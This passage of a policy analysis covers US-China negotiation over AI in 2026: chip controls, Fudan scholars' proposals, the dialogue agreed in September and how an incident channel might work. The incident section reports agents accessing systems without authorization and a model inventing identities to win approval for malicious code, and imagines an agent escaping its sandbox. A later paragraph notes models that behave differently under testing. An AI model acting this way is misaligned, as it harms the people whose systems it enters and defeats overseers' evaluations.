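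On October 16, 2026, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

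The draft supports Wang, though less strongly than it first appears. Each government now restricts what the other's companies can obtain, and China has begun to treat its AI as worth withholding, which his team hardly expected of a country that mostly followed. But the draft leaves published models alone, so it does not cut foreigners off from Kimi K3 or DeepSeek. Its simplified licenses for open-source exports also suggest that Beijing still wants Chinese models to spread, as Cai recommends. A better test will come when a Chinese laboratory builds a world-leading model and Beijing has to decide whether the laboratory may publish the weights.

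The forecast that the two countries would separate is therefore better supported than the forecast that China would lose more. Trade in the most advanced chips has nearly stopped, and both governments contributed to this. It is harder to say whether China has lost more than the United States. Chinese companies pay far more for compute than they otherwise would, while Nvidia's revenue has doubled in a year. But Wang's team also expected the United States to keep its lead across most of the field, and its lead in models is now small.

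### Why the evidence does not settle it

Nobody can observe how China would have developed with unrestricted access to American chips. Comparing China before and after the controls doesn't isolate their effect, because the first major chip rule came in October 2022 and demand for AI chips surged everywhere after ChatGPT's release that November. Even without the controls, Chinese chipmakers would have sold more and Chinese laboratories would have spent more on models. Beijing had also been subsidizing its chip industry since well before 2018, so some of the substitution that people credit to American pressure was already under way.

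No other country is a good guide to how far China would have got with more chips. India and France had better access to Nvidia's chips than China did and have not produced models as strong as China's, which shows that chips alone are not enough. But both countries began with smaller technology companies and fewer engineers than China.

A frontier Chinese model trained entirely on Chinese chips would help narrow the dispute, provided its developer published the cost and the source of the data. If it cost several times as much as a comparable American model, the controls would still be slowing China even though they had not stopped it. Output figures for Chinese factories would also help, especially for high-bandwidth memory, which Cai lists among China's main shortages along with advanced manufacturing and packaging. Sales figures will remain hard to interpret as long as both governments restrict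 the trade.

The November rule allows a comparison that is closer to an experiment. It should hurt Chinese companies that had been renting large amounts of compute abroad much more than those that had relied on chips at home, so researchers could compare how quickly each group's models improved before and after it took effect. If the companies that lost foreign compute fell behind, the difference would be a rough measure of how much the controls slowed them. The groups also differ in other ways, because the biggest companies are the most likely to have rented abroad and the best able to find substitutes. Even a clear result would cover only the short-term effect, which Wang, Cai and Anthropic already agree exists. The effect on self-reliance would take years longer to appear.

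## A broad settlement or separate steps: Wu Xinbo and Zhao Minghao

China and the United States have to deal with each other on AI long before anyone knows what the chip controls will achieve. Two scholars at Fudan's Center for American Studies have proposed different ways to do so. Wu Xinbo, the center's director, wants a "grand bargain" in which Washington would ease its technology controls as part of a settlement that also covers trade, Taiwan and international institutions. Zhao Minghao, his deputy, would divide technology into separate areas and have the two countries make progress where they can.

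### Wu's grand bargain

Wu made his proposal in *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China* (Wu 2025), which *Foreign Affairs* published on December 31, 2025. The Fudan Development Institute reposted it on January 5. He compared the moment to Nixon's visit to China in 1972 and to the Clinton administration's decision in the mid-1990s to engage with a rising China. These are the main exchanges he proposed:

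| Field | China would | The United States would |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | Buy more American products | Loosen export controls aimed at China and take civilian firms such as Huawei off the Entity List |
| Technology | Restrain its own limits on exports of rare earths and critical minerals | Reduce its ban on technology flows to China |
| Investment | Invest more in American manufacturing and open its service industry further | Remove obstacles to Chinese investment and ease limits on American investment in China |
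| South China Sea | Clarify its claims and stop using military superiority to expand control | Intervene less and support talks between China and its neighbors |
| Taiwan | Keep to "peaceful reunification" and curtail military activity around the island | Use its leverage to prevent any overt move toward independence, and accept any formula acceptable to both sides |
| Military contact | Be more open about its maneuvers | Rein in close-range reconnaissance and naval operations near China's coast |
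| World order | Spend more on mediation and public goods | Share leadership and discuss voting shares in the IMF and World Bank |

Wu proposes that the United States ease technology controls in two trades, one for Chinese purchases and one for minerals. An American negotiator could object to both. China can stop buying soybeans at any time, but the United States cannot take back chips it has sold. And China had already suspended its October 2025 mineral controls when Wu's essay came out, so Washington would partly be making concessions to keep a truce it already had. Wu answers that the technology controls have backfired by pushing China to innovate and costing American firms revenue, but the record on chips leaves this in doubt.

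Wu mentions AI only once in the essay, when he recommends bilateral dialogues on nuclear, space, cyber and AI threats, and he doesn't discuss chips by name. He puts technology controls on the economic side of the bargain and AI dangers on the security side. He never suggests that China should accept limits on dangerous AI in return for American technology.

Wu advised the two governments to begin with economic questions, then use the trust they had built to hold harder talks on regional security and institutional reform. Taken literally, his advice would put talks on AI risk in the later stage, though he doesn't say so.

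Wu thought the time was right because Trump, unlike Biden, does not see the rivalry as a contest between democracy and authoritarianism. Trump also wants to reduce America's burdens abroad just as China wants a larger role. Trump and Xi spoke warmly of working together when they met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and they could meet up to four more times in 2026. Wu argued that waiting would increase the risk of war, probably over Taiwan.

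Most of these reasons depend on Donald Trump, whose term ends in January 2029. *Can Washington still strike a grand bargain with Beijing?*, a reply on the Australian website Pearls and Irritations, asked what kind of America China would be dealing with after recent events in Venezuela and the Middle East. Su Liuqiang of the Shanghai Institutes pointed out that Congress is another difficulty, because it can pass laws to tighten restrictions that a president has eased by granting licenses.

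Wu sounded different when he spoke to Chinese readers. His *Foreign Affairs* essay set a goal of "productive power sharing", but in an interview with *World Affairs* eleven days earlier, he said the two countries should avoid a narrative of "redistributing world power", in Pekingnology's translation. He also expected their list of areas for cooperation to be much shorter than in better times. On Taiwan, he said that no one could stop reunification and that Washington should think about how to protect its interests during the process. An American who reads both texts may wonder whether Taiwan could refuse the "formula acceptable to both sides".

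### Wu on the Beijing summit

*Wu Xinbo on Trumps's China visit* (Jia, 2026) translates three interviews that Wu gave after the May 2026 summit. He called the calm that followed the Busan meeting "tactical stability", because he thought Washington had only wanted a breathing space after China's countermeasures. The new formula, "constructive strategic stability", was supposed to last at least three years and to rest on cooperation, whereas strategic stability in the Cold War rested on each side's ability to destroy the other.

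He was cautious about whether this would happen. Earlier Chinese and American leaders had also announced hopeful visions, so he wanted working mechanisms for trade, diplomacy, security and people-to-people exchanges. The summit produced two, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. He hoped technology would be among the next breakthroughs, because American companies feared losing the Chinese market for good and would press Washington to ease its restrictions.

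Wu saw Taiwan as the decisive test. He wanted the United States to stop selling arms to the island and to state clearly that it opposes independence. These terms are tougher than those in his essay, which did not ask for an end to arms sales. They are also harder for any president to meet, because the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 makes it American policy to provide Taiwan with defensive arms.

Wu didn't mention the planned AI dialogue in any of the three interviews, perhaps because he spoke too early. The foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue on May 19, a day after the last interview appeared. By July his language was more modest. In *Wu Xinbo on why Trump’s ‘America first’ foreign policy may be driving China’s rise*, a *South China Morning Post* interview, he told Chen and Cai (2026) that relations were moving toward "process management" and "dynamic stability", which sounds more like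 continual adjustment than a settlement.

### Zhao's modules

Zhao's proposal, from a short talk at the Shanghai Forum, appeared on May 6, a week before the summit. Zhao suggested sorting technological activities into basic research, commercial applications and sensitive military uses, then proceeding in a "gradual, pragmatic, and modular manner". Modules are attractive because each can have its own rules and pace, so a failure in one need not stop the others.

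Zhao named AI in nuclear command and control, biosecurity, and AI-related public goods for developing countries as subjects for cooperation, but he did not list what each module would allow. Together with his other work, these subjects give a fair idea of what he might accept.

In basic research, scientists could publish together, exchange students and study questions such as how to explain a model's decisions. The limits Zhao and Chen Yutong proposed in July would probably apply here, so work on testing models would be easier to include than work on training stronger ones.

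Commercial applications could include medical software, factory systems and translation tools. Companies would keep competing, but under rules that set out in advance what they could sell and where they could send their data. The public goods Zhao proposed might fit here too, for example a free model that helps African health ministries forecast outbreaks.

The military module would allow the least cooperation. Officers and diplomats could discuss how to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and how to explain an accident before it becomes a crisis, but neither military would help the other build anything.

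Biosecurity doesn't fit neatly into any of Zhao's three modules, since a model that helps design a vaccine may also help design a pathogen. Chips are even harder to place, because an H200 can be a commercial product, a research tool or a military asset, depending on who uses it. Zhao doesn't say which module should cover it.

The underlying problem is that Zhao sorts technology by use, while American controls rely heavily on a product's technical performance, destination and buyer. Suppose a Chinese company asks to buy 5,000 advanced chips for reading medical scans. Under Zhao's scheme, this is a commercial use, so the sale could go ahead. An American licensing officer would ask what else the chips could be used for. To adopt Zhao's categories, Washington would have to trust the declared use or find a way to check it, and supporters of the controls argue that it can't do either.

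### Must chip controls be part of talks on AI risk?

Zhao's approach works only if the two governments can discuss AI risk while still fighting over chips. Researchers at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance doubted that the subjects were so separate. In May they called chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. Outsiders can count licenses and deliveries, but they can't tell whether a government has shared an honest warning about a dangerous model.

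Chip sales are a poor measure of sincerity about risk. Beijing held back most of the approved H200s largely to protect its own chipmakers, which is little evidence of whether either government wants to prevent an AI disaster. The researchers did not make looser controls a condition for talks. They expected technical consultations, issue by issue, which is closer to Zhao's approach than to Wu's.

Americans also disagree about linkage, as Domino Theory, a news site, reported in May. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, thought China would use the talks to win concessions that would help it catch up. He wanted to pair a narrow safety dialogue with tighter controls. Anthropic argued that if Chinese models matched American ones, companies in both countries would rush their products and both governments would hesitate to regulate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent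 also thought talks were possible because the United States was ahead, but he didn't say how much that lead depended on export controls.

Paul Triolo, a consultant at the DGA Group, replied that denying China technology would make technical talks on safety harder. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby went further and proposed that Washington consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. He called the controls "an act of aggression" and pointed out that they had not stopped China from building powerful AI.

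An invented example shows when Mallaby's trade would make sense. Suppose easier chip controls are worth 4 points to China and cost the United States 3, while a safety pact is worth 5 points to the United States and costs China 1, because it has to reveal something about its models. One side would reject each deal on its own. Together they leave China 3 points better off and the United States 2, so both should accept:

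China: 4 − 1 = 3  
United States: 5 − 3 = 2

But if the pact is also worth 2 points to China, because Beijing fears AI accidents too, China should sign without any concessions in return. Linkage would then let it win concessions for something it already wants. So the dispute depends on how much Beijing values safety for its own sake, which Chinese negotiators have a strong incentive to understate.

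A weakness in Mallaby's argument is that the less the controls hurt China, the less it should be willing to give up to have them removed. He also has to explain what Washington could do if China took the chips and then abandoned the pact. Delivering the chips in stages would help, but only by letting Washington withhold those not yet delivered.

The case for tighter controls also has a gap. McGuire and Anthropic assume that a country with a comfortable lead will give up some of it to be careful, but Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the lead. China has less reason to accept common rules if it expects them to hold it in second place. Both objections make it less likely that tighter controls alone would produce cooperation, though neither means that Washington should sell the chips.

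The two governments can put chips and AI risk on separate agendas, but the same officials handle both subjects and know what is on each agenda. According to the Fudan researchers, Bessent led the American economic negotiations and also represented the United States in the AI dialogue. Mueller (2026) reported in *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* that officials discussed trade and AI together before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Two months later, Bessent's department helped write the rule on rented compute.

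### What has happened since May

The September summit at the White House launched the AI dialogue but left Taiwan and technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The talks therefore began without a settlement on chips. On November 16, the day Trump left for Asia, the administration issued a new restriction, its rule on rented compute, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that American officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response and that the administration was divided over chip sales.

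Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen three days later. He called for closer coordination on AI's security risks, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Beijing evidently did not make easier chip controls a condition for talking about AI risk, which is the best evidence so far that the two subjects can be handled separately. But this evidence is only a few weeks old, Xi was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that he would not have wanted to spoil, and China could still retaliate.

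Economic progress has been slower than Wu's plan required. The Board of Trade first met, by video, on November 13, six months after the Beijing summit and about two months after the two countries' teams discussed AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders had extended their trade truce only to January 10, 2027. By Wu's definition, that looks more like tactical than strategic stability.

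American politics has become less favorable too. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but his party had just lost ground in the midterm elections, which Wu had named as a risk. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that analysts thought Trump had gained little from three summits while Xi had strengthened his position. With that reputation, Trump would struggle to persuade Congress to accept a much larger deal.

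Washington has delayed arms sales to Taiwan without making a concession on the island. After the Beijing summit, Trump said he was undecided about a large arms package for Taiwan (Blanchard and Lee, *Taiwan says it has not been told by US*, 2026). The $14 billion package was still on hold in late September (ABC News, *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged*, 2026). Some analysts thought Washington might wait because Trump and Xi were due to meet twice more that year (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings*, 2026).

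In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States "does not support" Taiwan's independence, according to the Chinese account in Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). Wu had asked for the stronger word "opposes". In 1998, when Wu was a young scholar in Shanghai, he asked Bill Clinton about Taiwan, and Clinton also said that the United States did not support independence.

### How each route could fail

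A broad bargain has many places to break. If each of the seven fields in Wu's table had an 80 percent chance of agreement, independently of the others, the chance of agreeing on all seven would be

0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

Separate negotiations with the same odds would produce agreement in five or six fields on average. This comparison overstates the problem with Wu's approach, because he would proceed in phases and a concession in one field can secure agreement in another. But concessions in other fields are unlikely to secure agreement on Taiwan. Wu says China's position leaves no room for concession, and no plausible offer on soybeans or chips would persuade Congress to abandon the island. If the settlement has to include Taiwan, disagreement over it can prevent agreement on everything else.

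Separate steps have the opposite problem, because they are likely to fail in the fields that cause the mistrust. The two countries could agree on laboratory visits, medical software and an emergency telephone line while their armies prepared for war over Taiwan and Washington kept tightening its chip controls. Each agreement would be useful, but none would give either side much reason to revise its view of the other's intentions.

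Modules are also hard to keep separate in a crisis. Beijing suspended climate talks with Washington in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to the island. Neither subject had much to do with Taiwan, and nuclear risk is the kind of shared danger that Zhao wants the two countries to keep discussing.

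Events since May look more like Zhao's approach than Wu's, since the governments have opened an AI dialogue without settling Taiwan or chips. But the Taiwan arms package has been awaiting approval for much of that time, so no one knows whether the dialogue is independent of the Taiwan dispute or whether the delay has protected it. If Washington approves the package and China keeps talking about AI, Zhao's modular approach will have passed a serious test. Wu will have been right to put Taiwan at the center if China instead suspends the dialogue, as it did with arms control talks in 2024.

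## Which agreements on AI risk are possible, and what the governments have agreed

Cai Cuihong told Guancha.cn in August 2026 that cooperation between the United States and China on AI was necessary but that expectations should stay modest. She thought the two countries were unlikely to cooperate in the near term on core model capabilities, training data, advanced chips or military uses. In her view, a suitable subject generally meets three conditions: the risk crosses borders, neither country can handle it alone, and cooperation does not require either one to open up its most sensitive technology.

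Her main proposals were these:

- Humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Cai considered military miscalculation the most urgent problem, because armies increasingly use AI for early warning, intelligence and finding targets.
- The two countries should look for common ways to test advanced models for malicious code, for help with biological or chemical weapons, and for agents that depart from human objectives.
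- Each should notify the other of serious model accidents, technical failures and security incidents.
- Neither should use AI to attack hospitals, power grids, nuclear facilities or other critical civilian infrastructure.
- They should set standards for evaluating dangerous biological capabilities, without exchanging sensitive biological data.
- Their systems for labeling AI-made content should be compatible, including watermarks and records of where a file came from.

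She also suggested helping developing countries take part in international AI governance, and working together on public health, climate and disaster warning, which she thought would be the easiest kind of cooperation to explain to the public.

Cai's condition about sensitive technology is the hardest to meet. Content labeling meets it easily, because a labeling standard is useful only if everyone can read it. Nuclear command systems are highly secret, and they meet the condition only because a promise of human control doesn't require either side to show how its system works. If one side asked for proof, they would no longer meet it. Her conditions therefore help identify what the governments can promise each other, but are a poor guide to what they can verify.

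The ban on attacking infrastructure has a discouraging precedent. In 2015 a UN expert group with Chinese and American members adopted a voluntary norm against deliberately damaging another country's critical infrastructure. In 2023 and 2024 American agencies accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in US power, water and transport networks to be able to disrupt them in a crisis, and Beijing denied the accusation. A new ban on AI-run attacks would face the same problem of proving who was responsible.

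Zhao, whose short list also began with nuclear command and control, added biosecurity. Under a common standard for biosecurity, researchers could, for example, ask two groups of people without specialist training to plan a difficult laboratory procedure, and let only one group use the AI model. If 4 in 100 succeed without the model and 10 in 100 with it, the model has made a dangerous task noticeably easier. China and the United States could agree on the design of the experiment and the result that should worry a developer, while each wrote its own tasks and kept its own results. They would have to keep the tasks secret, because a list of the steps that defeat amateurs would help someone trying to make a weapon. But with different tasks, neither side could be sure that the other's test was equally hard.

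### Starting with terrorists and criminals

The Fudan researchers who studied the May summit thought it would be easier to begin with the threat from non-state actors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, this shifted the discussion from military competition and espionage to a threat that both governments could acknowledge. Analysts worried, for example, that criminals or terrorists might attack the global financial system. Neither government could expect to gain from such an attack, because both economies depend on that system.

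Police cooperation gives this idea some support. The two governments' September 2026 summit results included several joint drug investigations and dozens of arrests, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). In November Xi also mentioned successful work against telephone and online fraud, Xinhua reported. Investigators who already work together on such cases could also investigate frauds that use cloned voices or automated messages, without waiting for a new treaty.

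Keeping the models themselves away from criminals is much harder and would demand more of China. The leading American companies can close a suspicious account, but nobody can recall an open-weight Chinese model once people have downloaded it. Taken literally, Bessent's aim would require Chinese laboratories to stop publishing their most capable models, which would undo much of the strategy Cai recommends. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the approach to open-source models among the questions the dialogue must address. A promise to test models for dangerous abilities before publishing them would be easier for Beijing to accept.

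### From San Francisco to Beijing

In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to open government discussions on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this a modest result because neither side had specified the form or scope of the discussions. According to the American account, the two leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024 to discuss AI. Brookings describes the delegations as mismatched. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of American technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The likely reason, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, is that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship,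 as climate talks had once done, while Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing risk. China's technology and industry ministries had only supporting roles. The two sides issued no joint statement. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions.

That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Fudan researchers call this a milestone because it suggested that the AI talks could extend to strategic questions. The Biden administration had already promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human "in the loop", but Xi's commitment was new. The two leaders did not define human control or provide for any inspection.

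According to the Fudan researchers, a planned second round of talks never reached the agenda after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. His return is only part of the explanation, because the Biden administration had not held a second round in the eight months after Geneva either.

The subject came up again at the Beijing summit in May 2026. On the flight home, Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", and the Chinese foreign ministry soon confirmed the planned dialogue. AI was a minor part of the summit. According to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the White House presented the new boards for trade and investment as the cornerstone of the agreement. The Fudan researchers conceded that AI had not been a major separate item.

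Different officials also took over the AI talks. Another study by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance describes the Geneva round as science and technology diplomacy, and the new talks as a matter for the trade negotiators. The center thought this practical because the trade teams met often and had a working relationship. It also means that officials whose expertise is in tariffs may have to judge whether an AI model is dangerous.

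### The September agreement

Bessent was to lead the American side in talks planned for mid-September. According to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026), they would be the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return. China Daily reported on September 21 that the two teams had instead discussed AI during wider consultations on trade. Xi arrived in Washington two days later.

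The White House and the Chinese government have announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House published its text on September 25 in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published its own the next day. The wording is nearly identical, as the quotations in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show, but the White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and the Chinese government wrote "in November 2026".

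The two texts also give the technology different names. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", so the American text creates a Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for "SI incidents". The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, and Xinhua's November report used "super intelligence" only for Trump's remarks. The difference matters little if both sides mean the same thing, but the rules for the channel will need a definition. Most people use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so an official could otherwise argue that the rules don't cover an accident with an ordinary model.

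The leaders were further apart than these texts suggest. At the White House, Xi called for safeguards while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Three days after the visit, a foreign reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether Beijing had changed its position. The reporter said China had favored broad international rules, while the new mechanism seemed closer to the American preference for a narrow focus on safety and warnings. Spokesman Guo Jiakun did not answer directly, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). He repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel and said China was also willing to keep talking to Washington.

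The reporter's point was reasonable, because neither text on AI mentions ethics, developing countries or the UN. But Guo's answer is close to the Shanghai Institutes' 2023 advice to use both the UN and bilateral talks.

### October and November

At a Brookings event on October 6, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and Kyle Chan of Brookings hoped that the next official US–China exchange would make the dialogue regular and give the two sides a way to communicate about cross-border incidents. Chan thought both were feasible, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

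On November 10 Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected an exchange on keeping humans in command as well as the one on testing, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

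When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua. Trump named "super intelligence", along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation. On the same day he told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

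The only new commitment concerned human involvement in military decisions, and Bessent reported it the next day. In an interview quoted by AsiaOne, he described it in two different ways, first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing its target, while the second would let the drone choose as long as a person had ordered the operation. Xinhua's account has only Xi's general sentence about human control and does not mention a military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Until China confirms it, the commitment is best treated as an American report of a conversation.

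The September texts included a promise of another exchange in November. Neither Xinhua's report from Shenzhen nor Bessent's interview describes a separate session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials held one or the summit itself was meant to be the exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Proposals and outcomes

The table compares the scholars' proposals with the public record up to early December 2026. "Untouched" means the subject appears neither in the September texts on AI nor in the officials' accounts of Shenzhen.

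| Proposal | Proposed by | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Cai, Zhao | Agreed | Affirmed by Biden and Xi in Lima in 2024, without definitions or checks |
| Regular official talks on AI | Zhao | Agreed | Announced in September 2026; a further exchange due in November |
| Notification of AI incidents | Cai | Agreed in outline | No public threshold, staff or procedure |
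| Common ways of testing models | Cai | Under discussion | Bessent expected an exchange of good practice |
| Keeping advanced AI from terrorists and criminals | Fudan researchers | Under discussion | Bessent proposed a protocol in May; in September Xi spoke of preventing misuse |
| No AI attacks on civilian infrastructure | Cai | Untouched | |
| Standards for biological risk | Cai, Zhao | Untouched | |
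| Compatible labels for AI-made content | Cai | Untouched | |
| Joint help for developing countries | Cai, Zhao | Untouched | China pursues this separately |

The governments have agreed on subjects that require little technical work and have not taken up most of the others. Content labeling is a notable omission, because it meets all of Cai's conditions and threatens neither country's military. It may be too dull for a summit, where leaders can more easily announce a hotline than years of engineering work to make two watermarking systems compatible.

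Cai and Zhao made their proposals before the September agreement, so the table does not include their views of it. The governments have met Zhao's request for new talks, but none of his modules exists yet. The autumn's results did not exceed the low expectations Cai had asked for. They were good by the lower standard the Fudan researchers set in May, when they wrote that communication has value in itself when the conditions for broader cooperation are missing.

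China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) reports comments that two Tsinghua scholars made during Xi's visit. Zhou Bo said that it was a good thing as long as the two countries were talking. Sun Chenghao went further, hoping for named departments, regular contacts, a clear idea of which incidents require notification, and meetings between officials and technical experts. The September texts provide for regular contact but leave Sun's other points open.

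### How an incident channel might work

Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent leaves its test environment, breaks into servers abroad and starts copying patient records from hospitals in Ohio.

Someone first has to decide whether an event counts as an incident. Two recent cases, both described by ChinaTechNews, could count or not depending on the definition. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. Both cases probably fall below the threshold if only deaths or heavy losses count, but both may qualify if it is enough that an agent acted outside its developer's control. The broader definition would produce more false alarms but give earlier warning, because serious damage often appears last.

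The company then has to tell its own government. Australia learned of the June breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Governments can't share information that companies haven't yet reported to them, so a channel between them will work only if both countries require their companies to report promptly.

Beijing then has to call the right office. The Treasury leads the American side of the dialogue, but the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency would handle an attack on hospitals. In China, the foreign ministry handles diplomacy, but the internet and industry regulators are more likely to know the company. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless they have agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds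 and authorize a response.

A crisis call also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense ministry declined a call from the American defense secretary. In September 2026, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua. The memorandum would not necessarily cover a commercial accident.

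Finally, Beijing has to choose what to hold back. The short message Qi Haotian proposed, with the time, the sector and the likely culprit, would reveal very little. Beijing could add the addresses of the servers the agent was using, so that American engineers could block them. It could keep the model's weights and training methods secret, and perhaps the flaw that let the agent escape. The model's name would be harder to withhold, because hospitals would want to know whether other copies were running. Chan suggested beginning with "selective sharing", in which the two sides discuss incidents that are already public.

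A rough calculation shows when a government would use the channel. Let *p* be the probability that the incident will harm the other country, *B* the benefit to the sender of having given a warning, such as a lower risk of retaliation, and *C* the cost of what the warning reveals. The government should call if

*p* × *B* > *C*

If calling has a benefit of 50 and a downside of 10, a government should call once the probability exceeds 20 percent. If the agent came from a secret military laboratory and the downside were 40, the government should wait until the probability exceeded 80 percent. The channel would therefore work better for commercial accidents than for military ones, which are the most likely to start a war.

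Washington must also believe the call. Suppose that American officials think there is a 20 percent chance that Beijing ordered the hospital attack. Beijing tells them that it was an accident. An innocent government would always say so, but a guilty one would probably say the same, perhaps nine times in ten. The chance that the attack was deliberate is now

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.18

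The call has changed almost nothing. Now suppose that Beijing also sends computer logs showing how the agent escaped. An innocent government can always produce convincing logs, but a guilty one could fake them only one time in ten. The chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.02

A telephone line does little to reduce suspicion unless the caller provides evidence and someone at the other end can judge it. This is a good reason for Sun's request that technical experts meet regularly. The need for evidence also conflicts with Cai's conditions, because logs that would convince the other side may reveal how the model works.

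### What the skeptics object to

The most basic objection is that nobody can verify these promises. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at the Brookings event that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI because the two countries see the risks differently and negotiators lack the necessary data.

A promise of human control is much harder to check than the number of missiles. An inspector in a nuclear command center might find a button that an officer has to press, but could not tell whether the officer would question the computer's advice or approve it every time. Tests of AI models are not much easier to trust, because a laboratory could show visitors a weaker version of its model, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

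Outsiders could check a limit on the size of training runs more easily than a promise about behavior, because training leaves physical traces in chips, data centers and electricity use. But neither government has proposed such a limit, and it would be among the subjects on which Cai considers agreement unlikely for now.

Skeptics also suspect that each side will use the talks to gather information or to delay. Some former American officials openly want the talks partly to learn about China, and Chinese officials have the same incentive to learn about the United States. Before the September summit, each side had accused the other of using fear to its advantage. Trump called warnings about AI's threat to humanity a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and Chinese-backed media accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews.

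Bessent added to the difficulty when he said, in the interview about Shenzhen, that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A Chinese company that reported an accident through his channel would supply evidence for that view, and possibly for sanctions. Without some assurance about how Washington would use such reports, the company has a strong reason to keep quiet.

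Sheehan replied that technical exchanges can improve safety without binding either side. For example, a laboratory in Shanghai might learn to build a stronger sandbox, a closed environment in which developers test a model so that it can't affect the outside world. That laboratory becomes safer whether or not the Americans do the same. Such exchanges need no verification, because neither side gains by cheating. Human control of nuclear weapons is similar, since neither president has much reason to want a machine to start a war. The skeptics have a stronger case against a ban on attacking power grids, because a general might find such an attack useful.

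The charge that the talks are a way of playing for time is weak so far. Nothing the governments agreed on in 2026 slows down a laboratory in either country, and the talks did not stop Washington from tightening its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The charge would become more serious if officials began to delay laws or controls to protect the dialogue.

The charge about information is stronger. Cai's conditions let each government decide what to share, but the two can't settle sensitive questions without sharing sensitive information. Lewis thought standards, principles and guidelines, which are close to much of Cai's list, were a more realistic subject than arms control. Sheehan expected at best something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition.

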